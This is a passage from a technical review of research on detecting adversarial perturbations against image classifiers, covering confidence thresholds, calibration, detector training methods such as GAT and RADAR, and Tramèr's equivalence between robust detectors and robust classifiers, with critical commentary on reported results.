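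The rejection rate was lower for smaller changes. When the researchers computed FGSM images at 0.1 on a separate network and tried them on this one, it rejected 55.7%, classified 42.7% correctly and misclassified 1.6%, so many of the small perturbations it failed to detect did no harm. Detection depended much more on the kind of attack than on the size of the change. The network trained on FGSM images rejected only 9.6% of the images from the attack that changes a few pixels, and misclassified the other 90.4%.

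In one of their experiments, larger perturbations were harder to detect. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to detect signs of breast cancer from five blood serum measurements. With the extra category, it rejected 64.9% of attacks at a budget of 0.6 but only 6.7% at 1.0, and its error rate rose from 32.3% to 87.2%. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to the model's simplicity, since a small neural network with the extra category made errors on only 0.7% of the attacks at 1.0. A larger perturbation contains more evidence of an attack, but a detector that is too simple may be unable to use it.

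Metzen and colleagues got similar results on colour photographs in the same year. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, froze its weights, and attached their small detector network to one of its middle layers. They trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tried several kinds of attack with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and attacks with larger budgets were generally easier to detect. The detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that cut it below 10%.

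The researchers themselves judged that people could not see any of these changes. The bird survey makes this doubtful for the largest budget, since most of its participants noticed changes of 4/255, although they were looking at larger images. The detector still did well on perturbations small enough that people mostly miss them, so a perturbation can be statistically unusual without being visible.

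The detector's performance also depended on the size of the perturbations it was trained on. Detectors trained on small perturbations usually recognised larger ones, but the reverse did not hold. Metzen and colleagues trained and tested one detector on a weak L2 attack, using photographs from ten ImageNet categories, and it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a version of that attack with three times the budget was 78% accurate on the same weak perturbations, which shows that they were detectable even though the first detector had not learned to detect them.

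The perturbations that defeat an adversarially trained classifier vary widely in size. A detector trained only on large ones might miss the smaller ones that still fool the classifier on some images, so training it mainly on small perturbations looks safer.

Neither of these 2017 studies tested its detector on an adversarially trained classifier. They varied the perturbation budget but not the type of classifier, which adversarial training changes. Both detectors are also vulnerable to adaptive attackers. An attacker who knew about Metzen and colleagues' detector could reduce its performance almost to chance with changes of only 1/255.

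### Perturbations that look like another category

Adversarial training affects what a perturbation looks like as well as how large it must be to fool the network. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with large perturbation budgets against ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy versions of the originals, while attacks on the adversarially trained ones added recognisable features of another category, so the images could often pass for members of that category.

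They saw the same contrast in the gradients that guide these attacks. When shown as an image, an adversarially trained network's gradient highlights edges and other visible parts of the object, while an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. Their linear example suggests that this happens because an attacker has to change the strong features that the adversarially trained classifier relies on, which people are more likely to use too.

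Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, looked for the conditions that produce these recognisable changes. They start from an approximation of the worst-case loss for a small L∞ budget:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The first term is the ordinary loss, which places the decision boundary between the categories. The second term penalises a steep loss and so makes the model smoother. The paper argues that recognisable perturbations need both, because a well-placed boundary makes the gradient point towards real examples of the other category, and smoothness keeps the attack from getting stuck along the way.

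To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and attacked each one starting from random noise. Each attack took 2,048 steps towards a chosen category, with no limit on the total change. The images from the ordinary network still looked mostly like noise. Networks trained with a direct penalty on steepness gave images with some recognisable parts, such as tyres or antlers. FGSM and PGD training gave the clearest images, including a dog, a deer and a truck.

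Smoothness alone did not make the perturbations recognisable. Attacks produced nothing recognisable on a network trained with TRADES at β = 10,000, which puts almost all the weight on stable answers and led the network to classify every image as a ship. The network trained with TRADES at the usual setting of β = 6 was the most robust, but attacks on it produced less recognisable images than attacks on networks trained with FGSM or PGD.

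Attacks on these networks can reproduce incidental details of the training data. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that attacks targeting the category "horse" often produced images that included a rider, and roughly a fifth of the horse pictures in CIFAR-10 include one too.

Both studies rely on the researchers' own impressions of the images, and both used very large changes. Tsipras and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 0.125 (about 32/255), which is eight times the budget they used in training, and larger photographs with 50 times the training budget. They acknowledge that changes of this size can actually move an image into another category, in which case the network's new answer is right.

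Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs at ordinary budgets. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network at 8/255, people sometimes chose the same wrong category as the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases for a classifier that combines its own predictions at several image resolutions. Within 8/255, one attack changed an image of a house so that both the classifier and most people took it for a road, and another turned a sea into a mountain. These examples don't show how often this happens.

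Whether a person watching for attacks notices such a change depends partly on whether they have seen the original picture. Someone who remembers the house would see at once that the picture is different. Someone who sees only the altered picture might notice something odd, or might accept it as a road and agree with the classifier.

### How far the resemblance goes

An adversarially trained model can still be confidently wrong about images on which people largely agree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained with PGD at 4/255, and made 1,008 of these images. For each image, ten people chose between the two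 categories.

Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to split it from another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have consistently matched people's choices, but none did.

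A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree measurably more with people.

These images were not small changes to real photographs, so the results do not contradict the finding that perturbations of photographs often resemble another category. But they limit what we can infer from that finding. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a model only close to its training images. Further away, an attacker may find images that the model misclassifies but people do not. The results do not show whether people would find such images suspicious, because participants had to choose a category rather than judge whether anything was wrong.

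### What a noise detector would look for

Some detectors assume that perturbations look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) base their detector on the observation that natural fine detail, such as fur or grass, is related to the pixels around it, while an adversarial pattern is much more random. The detector increases local contrast, keeps only the fine detail, and passes the result to a neural network that classifies the image as adversarial or not. They report more than 99% accuracy against FGSM and PGD.

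Such a detector may have less signal to use when the target is an adversarially trained model. If the perturbation follows the edges of an object or adds part of another one, it is related to the content of the picture. Metzen and colleagues suggest that their detector worked by recognising images that had moved away from natural ones towards a nearby decision boundary. An image of a cat perturbed to look more like a real dog may stay closer to natural images, which would also weaken that signal.

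The larger size helps the detector. An L∞ attack often changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, even when the overall pattern has a recognisable shape, so some unnatural texture probably remains, and it is stronger at 8/255 than at 1/255. Whether this outweighs the effect of the recognisable shape is an empirical question. A direct test would be to attack an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, using the smallest perturbation that works on each image, and compare how many of the successful attacks the same type of detector catches at the same false positive rate.

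## Rejecting inputs on which the trained model is unsure

The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top category. The system rejects an input instead of answering if the confidence is below a threshold. A defender can choose the threshold using clean images, for example so that the system rejects 5% of them.

Rejecting inputs on which the model is unsure works fairly well for ordinary mistakes, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the confidence of right and wrong answers from an ordinarily trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10. On clean images, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. Under a PGD attack this figure fell to 28%, so the wrong answers were usually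 the more confident ones. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, it was 96%.

### Why ordinary models are confidently wrong

An attacker who reaches the decision boundary early can use the rest of the perturbation budget to increase the wrong category's lead. Suppose a model chooses between two categories and scores the correct one 5 higher on a clean picture, which softmax turns into 99% confidence. If each 1/255 of perturbation lowers that margin by 5, the attacker reaches the boundary at 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, the remaining 7/255 puts the wrong category 35 ahead. The model is then almost 100% confident in the wrong category, so any confidence threshold that rejects the attacked picture also rejects the clean one.

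An adversarially trained model's margin usually changes more slowly with the input, and its decision boundary is usually further away. The table gives the same calculation for a model whose margin changes by only 0.3 per 1/255. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a constant slope.

| Case | Confidence on the clean image | Minimum perturbation | Budget | Confidence in the wrong answer |
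|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 99% | 1/255 | 8/255 | about 100% |
| Trained model | 86% | 6/255 | 8/255 | 65% |
| Trained model, image near the boundary | 57% | 1/255 | 8/255 | 89% |
| Trained model, larger budget | 86% | 6/255 | 16/255 | 95% |

A threshold of 80% would accept the trained model's clean image in the second row and reject the attack on it, but it would fail against the attacks in the last two rows. If the slope is constant, the wrong answer ends up with higher confidence than the original right answer had whenever the minimum perturbation is less than half the budget. Nearly half of the successful attacks on Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained network needed no more than half the budget.

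Attackers can also aim directly for high confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tried this against ordinary classifiers protected by a confidence threshold that rejected about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, 99.4% of the successful attacks passed the threshold, as did 97.2% and 99.9% on two other image datasets.

### Confidence in 71 pairs of models

Grabinski and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes confidence more useful. They compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet) each with an ordinarily trained model of the same design, using clean images, PGD attacks and the Square attack. Square, which doesn't use gradients, makes random changes within the budget until the model's answer changes.

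The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the adversarially trained models were trained on extra images, while the normally trained CIFAR counterparts had only the original data. Some counterparts were also fairly weak. The one for a very large WideResNet classified only 87.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the best adversarially trained version.

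One of their measures is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

calibration error = ( E |c − P(right | c)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here c is the confidence and P(right | c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. With p = 1 the formula gives the average gap between the two, and with a large p the largest gaps dominate the result. The table gives the mean over the CIFAR-10 models.

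| Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained models | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The value of 0.67 on clean images is too high to be an average gap. If a model is right 95% of the time and its mean confidence is 98%, its average gap cannot exceed about 0.07. Grabinski and colleagues may have used a large p, which would explain the high value. The table is therefore weak evidence about typical predictions. They conclude that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, but are consistently less confident when wrong.

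Calibration error is also misleading when a model is almost always wrong, because it is then roughly the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the ordinary models got almost every image wrong, yet their calibration error was 0.22, about the same as the trained models' 0.23.

For a rejection threshold, it matters more whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near zero means wrong answers almost always have higher confidence. The table gives the AUC for six of the CIFAR-10 models.

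| Model | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18-layer network, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The same, with a different pooling method | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| The same, with learnable activation functions | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

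Confidence is almost useless for detecting errors caused by PGD in ordinary models, but very useful in adversarially trained ones. The averages over all CIFAR models show the same contrast when confidence is used to separate correct answers on clean images from wrong answers caused by PGD. Adversarial training slightly reduces the AUC on clean images, so confidence becomes a little less useful for catching mistakes there.

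Parts of the network's design also matter. Pooling layers shrink the image as it passes through the network. A version that removes high-frequency detail before doing so gave the best separation among the 18-layer networks. Grabinski and two co-authors had helped design this version. Activation functions, which transform each layer's output, seem to matter too, but this finding depends on a single model.

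The trained models were also less overconfident on images with common corruptions. On average, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but not for corruptions that change colour or brightness, such as fog.

### Did the models learn only to recognise gradient attacks?

On the Square attack, ordinary models were on average almost as good as adversarially trained ones at separating failures from correct answers on clean images. Ordinary CIFAR models also sometimes classified more of the Square images correctly. Grabinski and colleagues infer that adversarially trained models do better under PGD partly because they are fitted to the kind of attack used in training, which is mostly gradient-based.

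Another plausible explanation for the similar detection rates is that Square stops when the answer changes. It tends to leave an image just past the boundary, where the two highest scores are nearly tied and even an ordinary model often has low confidence. PGD continues to increase the loss after the answer changes, which can make a steep model confidently wrong. The two attacks therefore differ in when they stop as well as in whether they use gradients. A version of Square that kept raising the wrong category's confidence would help separate these explanations.

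Their other results are also mixed. Under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, the adversarially trained models among the six above had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for the others. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, an ordinary 50-layer network kept only 11.5% accuracy under Square, while the five adversarially trained networks kept between 42% and 61%, so adversarial training clearly gave them some protection.

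The experiments did not test attacks designed to get past the confidence threshold. PGD lowered the probability of the correct answer, which often raises confidence in a wrong one, but it did not specifically search for a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. The high AUCs are therefore good evidence about attackers who ignore the threshold, but weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to it.

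### Miscalibration can imitate robustness

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that gradient masking can also make text classifiers look robust when their confidence is very high or very low. They changed confidence directly by dividing every score by a temperature T before softmax. For scores of 4.0, 2.5 and −1.0, the top probability is 81% at T = 1, above 99.999% at T = 0.1 and 41% at T = 10.

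The experiments used a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks replaced words or altered characters, and used changes in the model's probabilities to choose the next edit. If the model is almost 100% confident before and after every edit, its probabilities don't show which edits help. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler (replaces words) | DeepWordBug (alters characters) |
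|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Same model, low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Same model, high temperature | 89.0% | 21.0% | 32.2% |
| PGD training | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.1% |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 67.0% |

Lowering the temperature appeared to triple accuracy under TextFooler without changing any answers. Some training methods accidentally inflate measured robustness in the same way. Normalising the gradients during PGD training raised the model's average confidence to almost 100%, and its apparent robustness rose too. An attacker can undo this by choosing a better temperature before starting the search, and Raina and colleagues report that most of the gain then disappears. They recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness evaluation.

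This is unlikely to explain the robust accuracy of the models that Grabinski and colleagues studied, because RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, which includes attacks that don't depend on the scale of the scores. The warning does show why a lower calibration error is weak evidence for a better detector. Changing the temperature can greatly change the calibration error, but with two categories it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so a threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs would catch the same attacks as before.

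### Training for low confidence on attacked images

Standard adversarial training gives each attacked image its original label and trains the model to be confident in it. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, introduced by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, instead trains the model to be unsure about attacked images. The target for a clean image is still 100% on the correct category. For a strongly attacked image, the target is equal probability for every category, which is 10% each on CIFAR-10. Smaller perturbations get a target in between. The halfway target, for example, is 55% on the correct category and 5% on each of the other nine.

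The training program searches within the budget for the perturbation that gives a wrong category the highest probability. It then updates the model using cross-entropy with the softened target. The resulting classifier uses a confidence threshold and needs no separate detector.

The method is meant to extend to perturbations larger than those used in training. In the last row of the invented example, an attacker with twice the training budget could raise the wrong answer's confidence to 95%. If the model has learned to become less confident as an image moves away from the data, its confidence may keep falling beyond the training budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this with attacks that maximise confidence, including larger L∞ perturbations and perturbations in other norms. They reported that rejection made the model more robust to these as well, although it was trained only on L∞ attacks.

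The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it sets no target for perturbations outside the training budget. Grabinski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU, the activation function in most of these networks, tends to increase confidence whether or not the answer is right. An evaluation must also include attacks on the unscaled scores because of a problem that Raina and colleagues identified, which is that a model with nearly equal probabilities everywhere gives little guidance to an attack that relies on those probabilities.

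### A separate class for adversarial inputs

Another approach is to give attacked inputs their own category. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2017 with a fixed set of attacks. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) instead generate new attacks against the current model throughout training.

In a plot of a network's last-layer output, attacked MNIST digits formed clusters that overlapped with the clean digits of the category the attacker had chosen. A detector that measures distance from the clean cluster can't separate the two groups while they overlap.

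Their network maps each image to a point and classifies it by the nearest of several fixed centres, one per category. If the point is too far from that centre, the system rejects the image. They set a separate cutoff distance for each category so that the system rejects 1% of the clean images. Another centre, at the origin, represents attacks.

Each round of training begins with a PGD attack that moves an image's point towards the nearest wrong centre. The attack succeeds if the point gets within that category's cutoff distance, so it has to both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Attacked images get the extra label if the attack succeeds and keep their original label if it fails. Training then moves the points of both clean and attacked images towards the centres for their labels.

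The method keeps the original label for failed attacks, because labelling every altered image as adversarial would teach the network to reject harmless changes. This also trains the network to classify slightly altered images correctly, so the method combines detection with ordinary adversarial training.

Joe and colleagues tested the system against seven adaptive and black-box attacks, using perturbations measured in four ways. They report worst-case attack success rates up to 45% lower than those for earlier detectors on MNIST and up to 27% lower on CIFAR-10.

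### Three labels for network traffic

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used a similar extra label for network intrusion detection. An intrusion detector reads records that summarize network connections and flags the malicious ones. The attacker alters a malicious record so that the detector classifies it as normal.

The study used about 6.3 million traffic records and eight attack methods. Alatawi generated the altered records against one neural network and tested them on 15 models. In the first test, the models had two labels, normal and attack. Alatawi then retrained them on clean and altered records, adding a third label, adversarial. Unlike Joe and colleagues, Alatawi gave this label to every altered record, whether or not it had fooled a model.

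The average attack success rate, the share of altered records classified as normal, fell from 0.56 to 0.25. Alatawi calls this a reduction of 44.46%, but it is about 55%. The stated figure is close to the share of successful attacks that remained, since 0.25 is about 45% of 0.56.

An ensemble of adversarially trained decision trees reduced attack success further, to 0.03. The abstract gives the starting value as 0.41, but the results section gives 0.56. The ensemble stopped every altered record from seven attacks, but 27% of those from the eighth still passed as normal.

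These results measure how well the models recognise familiar kinds of attack. The same eight methods produced the training and test examples, and none of them targeted the retrained models. A second classifier could identify the method behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, so the methods leave distinctive traces. A detector could learn these traces and still miss a new attack, or an adaptive version of an old one. The attacks also changed the numerical summaries directly, with no check that real network traffic could produce the altered values.

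### One detector per category

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, applied adversarial training to the detector itself, training a separate detector for each category. The method later became known as GAT, for generative adversarial training.

The detector for "cat", for example, trains on clean pictures of cats with the label 1 and attacked pictures of everything else with the label 0. PGD alters the non-cat pictures to make the detector classify them as cats. The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters only these pictures. The loss is cross-entropy on the two labels.

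When the classifier labels a picture "cat", the system scores the picture with the cat detector and rejects it if the score is too low. A second version drops the classifier and picks the category whose detector gives the highest score, again rejecting the picture if that score is too low.

The researchers attacked the classifier alone, the detectors alone, and both together. On MNIST, the system with a classifier caught every attack aimed only at the classifier, and the combined attack was the most effective against that system. They also tested longer attacks on the detectors. For the first CIFAR-10 detector at a budget of 8/255, increasing PGD from 40 steps to 500 lowered the AUC from 0.923 to 0.920. The second detector's AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.950. These small drops make it less likely that the training attack was too short, but they don't provide the performance guarantee the researchers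 describe, because a different attack might do better.

They also measured how large a perturbation an attacker needs to defeat the whole system. They set the threshold to accept 95% of clean images, then enlarged the perturbations until every attacked image passed. On MNIST the average L2 perturbation was 5.65, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier detector. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5, compared with 1.1. These figures are upper bounds on the perturbation needed, found with the researchers' own attacks.

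Yin and colleagues also found a weakness in relying on the confidence of a model trained with ordinary adversarial training. Starting from random noise, they could make images that looked like nothing in particular but received high scores from Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so a confidence threshold would accept them. Images that received high scores from Yin and colleagues' own detectors looked like the category in question, perhaps because each detector has to separate its category from a wide range of altered images. A major drawback of their method is that it needs a separate detector for each category.

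### RADAR's near-perfect results

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) introduces RADAR, a method that uses a single detector for all categories. It keeps an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a second network to label images as benign or adversarial.

The detector first learns from ordinary PGD attacks on the classifier. RADAR then trains it for another 20 epochs on attacks designed to fool both networks. The main difficulty for such an attack is that a change that helps fool one network may undo progress against the other, so the attack removes the part of each step that would do this. Every batch contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the loss is cross-entropy on the two labels.

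Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 categories from ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Before RADAR, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but their average AUC against the adaptive attack was only 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on the other two datasets. After RADAR, these averages rose to between 0.98 and 0.99. At a false positive rate of 5%, the adaptive attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 1%.

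The results suggest that the test attacks were too weak, because they became less successful as the budget grew. In a comparison with other detectors, RADAR withstood 99.2% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255, which is about 0.031. Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so the true success rate can't fall. The attacks at 8/255 must have missed some perturbations that worked at 0.01, and the attacks may have missed many others at both budgets.

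Lapid and colleagues also found that, after RADAR training, the attacker's loss soon stopped improving. They took this as a sign of resilience, but it could equally be a sign of gradient masking. Their attack used steps of 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255, which may be too coarse to find small weaknesses. A better test would use smaller steps, start from attacks that worked at smaller budgets, and include attacks that need no gradients.

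### A second classifier as a verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report much more modest results with a stricter test. They keep an ordinary classifier fixed and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a low probability, the system rejects the image.

The training attack is designed to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong category, push the verifier away from the correct one, and make the classifier's internal activity resemble its typical pattern for the wrong category, which the researchers call a signature. The verifier then trains on the attacked image with its original label. It also trains on clean images, with a penalty for differing from the classifier's probabilities. The system uses the signatures only during training.

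They attacked the classifier and verifier together and collected 1,000 successful attacks on the classifier for each test. At the thresholds used, the verifier rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images. The table gives the share of successful attacks that passed the verifier. STL-10 is a collection of photographs in ten categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
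| Carlini–Wagner style, L2 budget of 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

Two other L∞ attacks, which the verifier had not trained on, gave almost the same results as PGD. The verifier caught far more attacks than a simple confidence threshold, which nearly every attack passed. But more than half of the L∞ attacks still got through, even though the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. The system keeps the classifier's 93% clean accuracy, apart from the images it rejects, but it isn't clearly harder to fool than an adversarially trained classifier on its own.

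The L2 results show that a larger perturbation can be harder to detect if it differs from those used in training. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, an L∞ attack of 8/255 can reach at most 1.74 in L2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes. STL-10 images are normally 96 × 96 pixels, so the same L∞ attack can reach about 5.2. An L2 budget of 3.0 is small by comparison, which may be why the verifier caught more of the L2 attacks on STL-10.

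The signatures contributed little to detection. Without them, only 51% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier, although its accuracy on clean inputs was lower. Keeping the signatures but removing adversarial training let 99.8% of attacks through, so almost all the benefit comes from training on attacks.

GAT's detectors, RADAR and this verifier were all built to protect ordinary classifiers, which a tiny perturbation can fool. To catch every such attack, a detector has to accept a clean image and reject some images that are almost identical to it. An adversarially trained classifier would make this easier, since most of the images that fool it are further from the original. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test a detector with such a classifier, and neither did the GAT or RADAR papers. Even with that combination, Tramèr's theoretical work suggests that a detector can't be much more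 robust than the best possible classifier.

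## Detecting attacks by distance from the decision boundary

An attack that changes an image only enough to fool a classifier leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where another small change would restore the right answer. Clean images usually lie further from the boundary, especially after adversarial training. A detector can therefore search around each input and reject it if it finds a different label nearby. Confidence thresholds rely on the same idea indirectly, since confidence scores are a rough guide to distance from the boundary.

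### Turning a robust classifier into a detector

In 2022 Tramèr proved that such a search can produce a detector that is as robust at a budget of ε as the classifier is at ε/2. The detector searches for any point within ε/2 of the input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise it gives the classifier's answer.

To see why, take a clean image x that the classifier labels correctly everywhere within ε/2.

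1. The detector finds no other label around x, so it accepts x and answers correctly.
2. An attacker changes x into x′, at most ε away. The midpoint between the two is at most ε/2 from each.
3. Since the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, the classifier labels it correctly.
4. If the classifier gets x′ wrong, the midpoint is a differently labelled point within ε/2 of x′, so the detector rejects x′.

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. In principle, it yields a detector that protects the same 73.71% of images up to 16/255. But clean accuracy falls from 93.68% to 73.71%, because the detector rejects the 20% of images that the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change within 8/255, even when nobody has attacked them.

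The search radius can be larger or smaller than half the budget. Let d be an image's minimum perturbation. On the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one, the label stays correct for at least a distance d, so an attacked image within ε of the clean one is at most ε − d from a correctly labelled point. A detector with search radius r catches every successful attack on images whose d is above ε − r, but it also rejects every clean image whose d is below r.

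The table applies this to the network that Ding and colleagues trained with PGD at 8/255, for an attacker with a budget of 8/255. It assumes that the search is perfect and that the measured minimum perturbations are exact. The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

| Search radius | Clean images answered correctly | Images on which an attack could pass |
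|---|---|---|
| No detector | 85.1% | 38.7% |
| 4/255 | 67.7% | at most 17.4% |
| 8/255 | 46.5% | 0% |

A radius of 4/255 is best by Tramèr's definition of success, because 67.7% of images are both answered when clean and safe when attacked, compared with 46.5% for either of the other choices. 8/255 would still be better for a service that can tolerate many refusals but no missed attacks.

### When a rejection is costly

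Tramèr's definition gives full credit for rejecting any altered image, even one altered so slightly that the classifier could have answered correctly. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that such rejections can be disruptive. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in.

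Their example is confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method that trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on attacked images. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy when rejections counted as successes. But for 99.3% of test digits, some perturbation no larger than 0.02 triggered a rejection. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could do so with almost invisible changes.

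Chen and colleagues therefore require the system to answer correctly for perturbations up to some size a, and allow rejections only between a and ε. For two-category problems, they proved that a detector with search radius r does at least as well as the underlying classifier does against perturbations up to a + r or ε − r, whichever is larger. With ε = 16/255 and a = 0, the best radius is 8/255, as in Tramèr's result. If the system must answer up to 4/255, the best radius is 6/255 and the classifier has to be robust up to 10/255. They also showed that the bound cannot be improved in general, because on some simple problems no detector does better.

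Their own detector combines adversarial training with a check that the prediction stays the same near the input. On CIFAR-10, under attacks designed to account for the detector, its combined loss from errors and penalized rejections was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods.

### Turning a robust detector into a classifier

The converse also holds. Tramèr turns any detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects an input. If the detector classifies the input, the new classifier returns the same label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for any point within ε/2 that the detector accepts and returns that point's label. If there is no such point, it guesses.

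Suppose the detector succeeds on a clean image x, and an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x′, it labels x′ correctly, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, there is still an accepted point within ε/2 of x′, namely x. The search may find a different accepted point, but any such point is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly too.

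Unlike the first construction, this one doesn't lower clean accuracy. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Neither construction is practical as it stands, because both need an exhaustive search around the input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that exact methods can handle networks with at most about 100,000 activations.

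A defender can replace the exhaustive search with an attack such as PGD, but this takes many passes through the network for every input and may miss a differently labelled point. The alternative is a mathematical certificate that no such point exists. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a known Lipschitz constant provides one with a single forward pass. But the certificate gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so a detector based on it also rejects inputs that are far enough away when the bound is too low to prove it.

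### An audit of 14 detectors

The second construction can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr worked out the classifier that each of 14 published detectors would imply and compared it with the best robust classifiers of the time. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that researchers had built.

The comparison needs a single robust accuracy figure for each detector, counting rejected attacks as successes. When a paper reported only error rates, Tramèr used a pessimistic lower bound:

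robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − ordinary error rate

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a 5% ordinary error rate, missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0, and rejected at most 20% of clean images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% shows that the implied classifier would have at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0. The best real classifier had 10% at that budget.

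The table adds four cases. Two are detectors discussed earlier: Grosse and colleagues' extra-category network and GAT, which trains one detector per category. The others are a 2019 detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis and a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, which was one of the two whose results were plausible.

| Detector | Data | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
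|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | at least 98% | 94% |
| GAT | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (L2) | at least 90% | 66% |
| Miller, Wang and Kesidis | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

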